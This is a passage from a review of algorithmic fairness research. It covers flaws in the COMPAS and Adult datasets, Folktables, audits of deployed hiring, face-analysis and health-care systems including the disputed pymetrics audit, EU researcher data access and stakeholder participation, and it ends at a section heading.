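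A model that is unfair in reality can therefore look fair in the data. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80 of them in group A but only 40 in group B. A model flagged 60 of the 80 and 30 of the 40, so it appears to have identified 75% of reoffenders in each group. If it also flagged a quarter of the reoffenders police missed in each group, it identified 65% of all reoffenders in group A and 45% in group B.

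Other columns have similar problems. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who explained that police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests revealed little about a Black man but suggested something serious about a white man. A model trained on the number of past arrests would treat the two men alike. Courts also affect which outcomes appear in the data, since researchers can see whether someone reoffends after a bail decision only if the court releases that person.

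ProPublica also made a mistake in processing the data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein showed that the journalists had kept everyone with a new arrest, but had kept people without one only if the data followed them for two full years. Suppose a county scores 1,000 people at least two years before the data end, and police arrest 300 of them again within two years. It scores another 500 people later, and police arrest 100 of them again before the data end. The correct two-year rate, from the first group, is 30%. Adding the 100 people arrested from the second group but not the other 400 raises it to 400 out of 1,100, or 36%. Barenstein found that researchers had generally used the files without checking for this kind of mistake.

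Researchers also changed the dataset's six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could work out how 59 papers handled them, and 53 of those papers reduced the categories to two, either by deleting defendants in the other categories or by merging categories. Only one paper kept all six, and no other paper kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers used two categories partly because many fairness methods are easier to use with two groups, in which case the methods helped determine whose treatment they could examine.

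Even better records would not show how a court uses a score. Bao and colleagues give the example of Cook County, Illinois, which adopted another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2015. The tool's guidelines advise against ever using it to recommend detention, but the county recommended detention for defendants with the highest scores. A researcher would have to read the county's policy to learn this.

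### The case for shared datasets

The usual defence of a benchmark is that researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but still uses COMPAS, to compare its method with an earlier one that other researchers had tested on the same dataset. It presents the result only as a technical comparison and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth. That is a reasonable use as long as nobody cites the result as evidence about courts. Fabris and colleagues add that when a paper uses a familiar dataset, readers can at least tell that the data were not invented to suit the method.

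Papers that use the same dataset may prepare it differently. Simson and colleagues studied nine papers that used Bank Marketing, a dataset about telephone sales by a Portuguese bank, and found seven different ways of preparing it. The papers differed, for instance, in which version of the dataset they used and the ages at which they divided customers. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and compared how the models ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.75 for rankings by predictive performance but only 0.04 for rankings by fairness, so the fairest model on one preparation could be among the least fair on another.

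Readers often cannot check for such differences. Of 262 experiments that Simson and colleagues examined, 98 gave too little information to tell which columns the model had used, and another 34 required a guess. Cooper also found that individual models trained on the same data can differ radically in their error rates for each group. An apparent improvement in fairness may therefore come from the choice of model or how the data was prepared rather than from the new method. Researchers could reduce both problems by publishing their code and testing many models, without giving up public datasets.

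Privacy is another reason to reuse public data. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as religion and health, which makes new datasets harder to collect. None of the 36 datasets Simson and colleagues studied included religion. But the COMPAS dataset protects privacy poorly, since it combines people's criminal histories with details that make them easy to identify.

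Many researchers also cannot get data from the organisations that use algorithms. Over 100 of the datasets that Fabris and colleagues documented appeared in only one article, partly because some of them are not public. Access is sometimes possible, since their list includes data from the hiring company pymetrics, child protection services in Allegheny County and the Los Angeles City Attorney's office. When such records stay private, other researchers cannot rerun the analysis, so a study that uses them may be closer to practice than an experiment on the Adult dataset but harder to check.

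### Folktables and the attempt to retire Adult

Ding and colleagues responded to Adult's faults by building a replacement called Folktables. It uses the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must answer by law. Folktables has five ready-made tasks:

- whether someone earns more than $50,000
- whether someone has a job
- whether someone has public health insurance
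- whether someone lives at the same address as a year earlier
- whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes

Researchers can run each task for any US state or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018. The income task includes data on about 1.66 million people, over 30 times as many as the Adult dataset.

Ding and colleagues compared states and found differences that researchers could not have found with the Adult dataset. One fairness method reduced the gap in positive predictions by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When they adjusted a model to give racial groups equal rates in one state, the rates often became unequal in another. Time mattered less, as a model adjusted on national data from 2014 still gave nearly equal rates on 2018 data. A researcher who tests a method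 on a single table therefore has little basis for predicting how it would perform elsewhere.

Newer and larger data did not by itself make the models fairer. Among people who earned more than $50,000, a model trained on the rebuilt 1994 data correctly classified 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people. With the 2018 data, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points.

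Folktables is newer and better documented than Adult, and it lets researchers vary the income threshold. But like Adult, it consists of survey answers, not an organisation's decisions about people, so an experiment on it still fails the deployment test. Ding and colleagues say that they built it to compare fairness methods, not to study inequality in employment or housing, and that it covers only the United States.

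Fairness researchers have started using Folktables, but they still use Adult more. Simson and colleagues checked fairness papers from FAccT and ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2023 and found 13 uses of Adult, 10 of Folktables, 8 of COMPAS and 4 of German Credit. Adult accounted for 20% of all dataset uses, down from 30% in their earlier sample. Part of that fall may be because the 2023 check also included papers on other kinds of data, such as images. Adult and Folktables, which both contain US census data, together made up 36% of uses. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's list of nine datasets does not include Folktables, although some of their studies came out before it existed.

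Researchers can also use Folktables much as they use Adult. For its income task, *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) uses only 2018 data from California and keeps the $50,000 threshold that Ding and colleagues chose to match Adult. The data is newer than Adult's, but data from one state can't show the differences between states that Ding and colleagues found.

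## Audits of systems in use

Auditors test a system that somebody else built and that an organisation already uses, whereas researchers who run a benchmark experiment test a model they trained themselves. Auditors can therefore find faults that no public dataset would reveal. Their findings depend on the access they get, which the company being audited often decides.

The word "audit" has no fixed meaning, so an employer who hears only that a product has passed one doesn't know what the auditor checked. HR Brew's *what does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) describes three vendors of recruitment software that used the word differently. Pymetrics hired computer scientists to test its engineering, HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language.

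### Four ways to collect evidence

Some audits need no permission from the company. To learn whether a screening tool treats Black and white applicants alike, an auditor can:

1. Write résumés that suit a particular job.
2. Copy each one, changing only the name or another sign of race.
3. Submit both copies to the tool.
4. Count the pairs in which only one copy passes.

Suppose that in 90 of 1,000 pairs, only the copy with the white-sounding name passes, and in 50, only the copy with the Black-sounding name passes. The copies are otherwise identical, so either the name or chance must explain the gap of 40 pairs, or four percentage points, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

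Auditors of search engines and social media do much the same with sock puppets, programs that impersonate particular kinds of user. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) distinguishes these from "carrier puppets", whose actions also reach real users, as when a researcher buys an advertisement to see who receives it.

Auditors can test hiring software by submitting invented résumés and changing the names, which requires only the access that any customer has. They learn how the system treats invented people, but not how often real people get the same treatment. If they send the résumés to employers instead, they can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected them. Some products are hard to test this way. Pymetrics, for example, screens applicants with online games, which don't include a name that the auditor could change.

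Other auditors ask users to donate data. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or download their account history and share it with the researchers. In a related method, which Bandy calls crowdsourcing, researchers pay users to carry out set tasks. The evidence comes from real accounts, but volunteers are rarely typical users. No two volunteers differ in only one respect, so if men and women see different job advertisements, the cause could be their sex or their past clicks. Volunteers also cannot donate advertisements that the platform did not show them.

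An auditor who has the operator's own records can examine everyone the system scored. A company may supply these records under an agreement, or a public agency may release them, as the Broward County sheriff's office did for ProPublica. But the operator decides what to record, so the records may omit race or stop before the final decision. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of academic work with social media companies, also argues that researchers who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers make their findings harder to replicate.

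In a cooperative audit, a company lets outside auditors read its source code and internal documents. The auditors can check whether the software does what the company says and try to break it in ways that no customer could. In return, they usually accept limits on what they examine, and they have to trust that the code they see is the code in use.

Auditors disagree about whether they need to see inside a system. *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by an auditor on the blog mathbabe, argues that how an algorithm works doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. Outsiders have trouble working out how to repair a faulty system, but the post treats repair as a separate job that would give an auditor a conflict of interest.

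### Face analysis and health care

The best-known outside audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), appeared at the first FAccT conference. It tested three commercial products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that infer a person's gender from a photograph. About 80% of the faces in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled them by gender and skin type.

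*Gender Shades* reports that the products were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. A company that checked only its overall accuracy could easily have missed this gap. So could a company that compared men with women and lighter with darker skin separately, because each of those comparisons averages the worst group with a better one.

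*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, AIES 2019) then examined whether public criticism had changed the products. All three companies released new versions within seven months. On the same set of portraits, error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

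The contrast suggests that naming companies leads them to improve their products, but this was not a controlled experiment. The first audit did not test the Amazon and Kairos products, so they might also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The three named companies also knew which kind of photograph their products had failed on, and a product can improve on official portraits without improving as much on other images, such as security camera footage. Both audits pass the deployment test because customers could buy these products, but neither could trace what a customer did with a wrong answer or whom it affected.

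*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies software that picks out patients for extra care, such as additional nursing support. It uses risk scores and medical data from a large US hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were.

At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The developers had trained the software, without race as an input, to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. If two equally ill people will receive $10,000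 and $8,000 of treatment, an accurate prediction of cost ranks the second as less in need.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that only compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had a separate measure of health. By their estimate, selecting patients by illness would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the pattern in its own national data. A version that also predicted health reduced the measured bias by 84%, but it was tested on existing records, so the result does not establish that patients received better care.

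### The pymetrics audit

*Gender Shades* audited the companies' systems without their permission, and Obermeyer and colleagues approached the manufacturer only after they had their results. Wilson and colleagues worked from the start with the company they audited.

Wilson and colleagues worked with the company from the start.

Wilson and colleagues wanted to establish whether pymetrics kept its promise that no model would go live unless it passed the four-fifths rule. The contract between Northeastern University and pymetrics, which Wilson has posted online, ran from March to July 2020 and paid the university $104,465. The auditors asked five questions and answered each in the company's favour:

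- **Does the code apply the rule correctly?** It does, for two genders and five racial or ethnic categories.
- **Do the models use race or gender as inputs?** They do not. The company uses this information only to test a finished model.
- **Could a client smuggle in a biased model?** The auditors tried supplying manipulated data about a client's staff, but every biased model failed the check.
- **Could an employee release an unfair model?** Nothing in the software prevents it. The company relies on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
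- **Does the preparation of the data distort the check?** When players skip part of a game, the company fills the gap with the median value. Some groups had more gaps than others, but other ways of filling them barely changed the result.

The auditors read code from seven completed client projects and had full data for one. Pymetrics chose the projects, five of them at random. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and later watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

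The auditors agreed to leave a longer list of things unquestioned, including the choice of the four-fifths rule, the demographic categories, and combinations of those categories, such as Black women. Combinations mattered to the company because it could be sued for choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the law does not require. The auditors also did not examine the company's yearly checks on real applicants or whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

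Wilson and colleagues defend cooperation mainly as a way to get access. A company can open its code to experts without exposing it to competitors, and a good experience may persuade other companies to do the same. They accepted money because unpaid audits would exclude researchers without other funding and exploit graduate students. To protect their independence, they had Pymetrics pay the university instead of them, in full, before they delivered their findings. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before publication but could not edit the results.

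### Who pays and who is missing

Young and colleagues consider these safeguards inadequate. They point to medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor. Each trial may be rigorous, but companies can influence which questions researchers ask, how they interpret the answers and which results they publish. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the pymetrics paper if the product had failed.

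This objection is weakened by the contract, which allowed the auditors to publish a failing result without the company's consent, though probably without the four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, who co-wrote the conference paper. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, all at Northeastern, had written the original report for the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by themselves. The two sides agreed to write the conference paper together only after the audit. According to that paper, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the methods or results.

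Young and colleagues also object to the conference's role. In their view, accepting the paper certified a disputed product as fair, and the company then used that certification in marketing and lobbying. FAccT reviewers do not see authors' names, so they may not have known that company employees had helped write the paper. Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

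There is evidence that the company promoted the audit. The contract let pymetrics use the university's name in a press release, and Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that its chief executive mentioned the audit when discussing New York's hiring law. The evidence that the conference made a difference is weaker, because the company post that Young and colleagues cite is dated May 2020, before the auditors had finished and ten months before FAccT published the paper.

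Young and colleagues' other main complaint is that the audit left out the people it was supposed to protect. Wilson and colleagues spoke with the company's staff but not with applicants, and they took the definition of fairness from regulators and the company. Young and colleagues argue that employers can use a product that meets the legal standard to defend themselves against discrimination claims, which workers already find hard to prove. An applicant might have asked why a game should decide who gets an interview, but the agreed scope excluded that question.

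Young and colleagues want computing conferences to keep a public register of research funding. They also want FAccT to give activists and advocates a much larger share of its programme, perhaps a majority. FAccT began publishing more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, but disclosure alone would not have changed this audit, because the published paper already described the payment and the agreed limits.

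Wilson and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Wilson has posted the contract, budget and final report on the *Algorithm Audits* web page, along with a signed promise not to work for a competitor. Some later authors have judged the audit favourably. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats it as a working example of accountability, in which outsiders requested and received information, then reached their judgement without the company.

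### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT, examined what the 2020 audit had left out. The study used pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company test models for adverse impact before release? | Did released models have an adverse impact on applicants? |
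| Evidence | Code from seven projects, full data from one | Scores and recommendations for 3.4 million applicants |
| Authors employed by pymetrics | Four of eight | None |
| Result | The check works as advertised | 10.6% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants |

Pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and the company had earlier published a similar result. But these figures pool jobs, while US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and pooling can hide large differences. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass for one job, and the numbers are reversed for another. Each job fails the rule with a ratio of 0.67, but the pooled pass rate is 50% for both groups.

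When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants. They counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. About 5% of positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants.

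The two studies do not contradict each other. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a reference group of past players, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each demographic category. The people who later applied for a particular job could differ from that group in ways that changed the pass rates. Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not check whether the group was representative, and expected the company's yearly checks to catch such problems. The company may well have withdrawn some of the failing models after those models had already screened applicants.

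Young and colleagues were therefore right that the scope of the audit mattered. It is less clear whether the money mattered, because an unpaid team that read the same code would probably have reached the same conclusion. The case also partly supports mathbabe's view, because access to the source code was less informative than a record of who passed.

About 60% of applicants in the records had not reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to undercount the affected positions. They also don't know how well the models predict performance at work, or what employers did with the recommendations. Adverse impact does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

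Because the records follow each applicant across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also study repeated rejection. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. The company reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor session can count against someone at several employers. The data cannot rule out that some of the people rejected every time were unsuitable for all ten jobs.

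As a check, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison suggests that sharing a vendor links employers' decisions, but the two datasets cover different jobs and countries and record different outcomes (callbacks and recommendations).

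Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Auditing generative AI

Employers can also use general-purpose AI products to evaluate résumés, and auditors can test these products from outside. Webster did this with matched résumés and found racial and gender biases that varied with the context. Some of the platforms that had seemed unbiased were mostly matching keywords.

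A program that passed half of all résumés at random would do very well in a paired test, since the name would make no difference, but it would be useless for hiring. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality". The four-fifths rule has the same weakness. Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics did not examine whether the company's games were useful for hiring.

Webster also describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues analysed data from an earlier audit of age discrimination in hiring. Some classifiers looked fair by the usual measures, but a ten-percentage-point gap remained once the researchers corrected for bias in the labels. In some conditions, a different group seemed to be at a disadvantage.

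Generative products are harder to audit. The same question can produce different answers, so comparing one pair of résumés proves little, and a company can update its model before the audit is published. The size of a bias may also depend on the instructions, such as whether an employer asks for a score out of ten or a shortlist of five, so an audit that uses different wording from the employer's may overstate or understate it.

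### Which companies, countries and languages

Bandy searched for audits of systems in commercial or public use and found 62. Of these, 29 dealt with distortion, such as search results that favour some news sources, and 21 with discrimination. Search engines were examined in 25 audits, advertising systems in 12 and recommendation systems in 8. Many audits studied Google, but few studied Twitter, LinkedIn or TikTok. Auditors seldom examined source code.

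Bandy excluded 13 papers because the systems they studied were not in public use, such as simulated recommendation algorithms, and another nine because they studied how people experience a system rather than how it behaves. These rules select research on deployed systems but exclude much of the research on the people those systems affect.

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) updated the search to the end of 2024 and found 176 audits. It counted only platforms that the public can use directly, which excludes police facial recognition and most software in courts or welfare offices, so comparing its total with Bandy's 62 probably understates the growth in audits.

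Research has found that auditors still concentrate on a few platforms, on the United States and on content in English. Limited access doesn't explain this, because anyone with an internet connection can test a search engine in Polish or Hindi. Most auditors also work in the United States and a few European countries. Audits that compare groups of people often reduce race or gender to two categories.

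The imbalance limits how far the findings apply elsewhere. If a platform favours right-wing posts in the United States, the same code could have a different effect in a country with six major parties, because it would be selecting from different posts. A few audits have been much broader, including one that covered a social media platform in all 191 countries where it operated.

Urman and colleagues ran their main search in English. They also searched in five other European languages and Mandarin but found no empirical audits, so language bias in the search probably doesn't explain much of the pattern.

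### Legal access to company data

Companies hold most of the usage data, which Strauss and colleagues gave as one reason for the shortage of post-deployment research. The European Union has given researchers a legal right to access some of this data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, and it gives researchers two ways to get data from them.

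Researchers who want data that are not public apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose an alternative. The detailed rules for these applications took effect only in October 2025.

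The other route covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it too, and they do not need a regulator's approval first.

Platforms' terms of use often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which many outside audits rely on. Two of the pymetrics auditors, Wilson and Mislove, challenged the US computer crime law because they wanted to test hiring websites with invented profiles. In March 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researchers' accounts. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed.

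In the EU, a platform that blocks eligible researchers now risks a penalty. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach was obstructing access to public data, partly through terms that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping it.

Article 40 does not help with audits of hiring vendors, because they are not large online platforms. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools, and BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covers the pymetrics product. But the law gives independent researchers no access to the data. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance seems to let auditors combine results from several employers, the same pooling that hid the gaps in pymetrics' records. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

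Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider a right of access to hiring data, similar to the one for platforms. They worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share records voluntarily. Their agreement with pymetrics ran until the end of 2025. It required them to delete the data within a day of that date and barred them from sharing it, so other researchers cannot check the analysis unless pymetrics agrees to supply the records again.

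## How far affected people are studied and involved

The pymetrics auditors did not speak with job applicants. Other researchers do involve affected people, but what they call "participation" ranges from a paid online task to a formal say in whether a city buys a product.

### Five degrees of involvement

At the lowest level of involvement, people appear only as rows in a dataset, like the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit. Researchers using their records can learn only what the bank recorded.

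Studies that ask crowd workers to judge invented cases at least collect people's opinions. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 people for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker compared up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, the worker saw the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people and each algorithm's predictions for them, then chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory. A program selected the next pair to narrow down which of four fairness definitions best fitted the worker's answers.

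The choices of 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario matched demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. The display may have encouraged this result, since workers could see at a glance whom an algorithm had flagged but had to calculate error rates to compare them. In a smaller trial where these calculations were done for the workers, demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people on crime, but only 9 of 20 on cancer.

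Researchers can also talk to people subject to a real system, as in the interviews with blind and low-vision job seekers. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the example of an algorithm that assigned pupils to public schools. Robertson and colleagues found that the school district had built it around values that parents did not share. Checking whether the algorithm followed its instructions would have missed this, because the parents objected to the instructions themselves.

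In joint design, affected people help write the rules. Kim and colleagues describe a project by Lee and colleagues in which the communities affected by a food donation service worked together to build the policy for allocating deliveries.

At the highest degree of involvement, affected people share power over whether anyone uses the system at all. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) discusses Oakland, California, where the city may not acquire surveillance technology until a commission of civilian volunteers has reviewed it and the council has approved it. The council must first find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission only makes recommendations, so most residents have a say only through the councillors they elect.

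Datasets and crowd experiments provide little information about lived experience. German Credit records whether a borrower repaid, but not whether the bank explained the terms or what the borrower went without to keep up the payments. Crowd workers can give their own views, but only on the question they are asked. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, so a worker could not answer that courts should use neither. The researchers acknowledge that the workers had no personal stake and might have chosen differently if an algorithm could have judged them. People who have been through a system can raise issues the researcher didn't think to ask about, as the job seekers did when they described using their own tools to get past hiring filters.

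### Whose data FAccT papers use

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined which countries' people appear in FAccT research. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of the 416 papers reviewed from 2018 to 2022, 128 had data on people from an identifiable country. Of these 128, 84% drew only on people in Western countries, and 63% only on people in the United States. Nine drew only on people outside the West. At CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, 76% of comparable papers drew only on people in Western countries.

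Ninety of the 128 papers used only ready-made datasets. Another 35 used only data the authors collected themselves, for instance through interviews, surveys or workshops, and three used both. So 38 papers, or 9% of the 416, reported new data from people in a known country. The true share of papers with new data from people must be somewhat higher, because Septiandri and colleagues left out studies that did not say where the participants lived. But some of the 38 probably surveyed people with no connection to the system in question.

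The study's participant totals are much less informative, because it counts the people in a dataset again for each paper that uses it. Thirteen papers used German Credit, so its 1,000 borrowers became 13,000 participants, more than four-fifths of the German total of 15,750. Counting them once would cut that total to 3,750. An interview study with 17 people adds 17 participants, while the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 rows and appeared in 23 papers, could add 1.1 million to the American total.

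Septiandri and colleagues did this deliberately, to show how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets. It works for that purpose, but their figure of 16.6 million US participants is not the number of individual Americans studied. The 84% and 63% are more reliable because they count papers, although reuse affects them too, since every paper that uses Adult counts as another paper about Americans.

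The study's statistical test does not clearly support the claim in its summary that only researchers who collected data from local participants added diversity. Papers with newly collected data were slightly less Western, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 35 such papers, the test could also easily have missed a real difference.

### How often researchers involve affected people

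Even researchers who set out to involve people usually give them little to decide. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 80 papers on projects with outside stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports that most of these projects gave stakeholders no power over the core objectives. Pandey and Saxena say the same survey showed that most projects were consultative, meaning that the developers asked for people's views and then made the decisions themselves.

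Kim and colleagues reviewed 202 papers on equity from before October 2023 to measure how common participation is. Of these, 141 came from human-computer interaction (HCI) and 61 from fairness conferences, mostly FAccT and AIES. Stakeholders took part in designing the technology in 19% of the HCI papers and 7% of the fairness papers (about four papers). Far more of the fairness papers proposed an algorithm or system (39%) or a framework (38%).

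The 7% leaves out studies that interviewed people only to document a problem. Kim and colleagues classed those as research that identifies existing inequities, a category that covered 47% of the HCI papers and 10% of the fairness papers. They also searched only for forms of the words "equity" and "inequity", so they missed participatory projects that used other terms. Just six of the more than 800 authors had papers in both the HCI and fairness halves of the sample.

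Counterspeech means replying to hateful posts instead of deleting them, and computer scientists have been trying to automate the replies. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, suggests that involving affected people is becoming less common in this research. On a scale from Delgado and colleagues, the reviewers rated six studies "Consult", the lowest level, and four more "Consult/Include(?)". In 26 studies, the authors or other academics labelled or evaluated the replies.

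Dinkar and colleagues conclude that there has been "something of a downturn" in involvement, and their list of studies supports this. They mark stakeholder involvement in six of the 23 studies published up to 2022 (26%) and four of the 51 published from 2023 to early 2025 (8%). Including four other recent studies that they label as possible cases would raise the later figure to 16%. The numbers are small, and the share fell mainly because many more researchers entered the field without working with stakeholders.

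Part of the reason is that researchers reuse data. Nearly half of the studies took hateful posts or replies from an existing dataset, and about two thirds of those used some version of CONAN, which staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) helped write in 2019. Later researchers could therefore use NGO workers' replies without speaking to any of these workers.

Dinkar and colleagues also held focus groups with five British charities that deal with online abuse of women. The participants wanted information that the datasets lack before deciding how to reply, including when the message was posted, how many followers the poster had and how well the poster seemed to know the target. A reply to an old post can draw new attention to it. Some participants favoured sarcasm towards an abuser with a large following, but a kinder tone towards a young person at risk of becoming more extreme.

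The existing datasets contain none of this information, and about 43% of the studies did not identify the group targeted by the hate. A researcher could not have found this problem by testing software on the same datasets. However, the focus groups covered only one kind of abuse, and Dinkar and colleagues did not test whether following the charities' advice makes replies more effective.

### Who is named, and on what evidence

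In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro also measured how often AI researchers address anti-Black harm. Of the 69,290 abstracts they counted, only 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities. All 77 were from ethics papers, 1.8% of the 4,226 in that category. None of the 2,182 safety papers named these communities, and only eight mentioned race at all.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the zero is partly due to the definitions. They told the models to class research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it was mainly about a safety problem. For example, several papers found that methods for filtering toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and these counted as ethics papers even though the filters are a safety measure.

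The 2022 survey recorded whether papers named affected groups, but not what evidence the authors had about them. Silva and Oduro recorded both.

| Evidence used | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) | Papers naming Black communities (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% | 14% |

Papers that named Black communities were about twice as likely as ethics papers in general to use data from participants, and four times as likely to use evidence from deployed systems. Naming a specific community is therefore a sign that a paper draws on evidence from people or deployed systems, but a weak one, since only about 16 of the 77 papers used data from participants.

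The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed interviews that authors mentioned only in the body of the paper. A human check corrected the label for naming Black communities in four cases, and each time the model had missed a paper that named them, so the count of 77 is probably too low. The figures also don't describe FAccT and AIES in particular, because about two thirds of the ethics papers came from general conferences on machine learning and language technology.

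### What companies do

Governments, charities and international bodies now advise companies to involve the people their AI systems affect. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that 26 recommended involvement as a way to give other people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially, mostly about one system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

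Of the developers surveyed, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So about two thirds or more of the developers whose systems affected non-users had not involved them. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

The most common reason for involving stakeholders was to understand their needs (58%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Developers most often asked outsiders to try a prototype (42%) or test how easy the product was to use (41%), and by that stage the company has usually decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. Eight said stakeholders' wishes could conflict with the company's commercial interests.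 One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and learned that they would act only if bad press threatened the company's figures.

Most respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they were mainly men in the United Kingdom. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the topic, and developers in general may involve stakeholders less. Kallina and colleagues doubt that companies will change without outside pressure. They suggest a law requiring companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on its purpose with affected communities.

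### Asking people to define fairness

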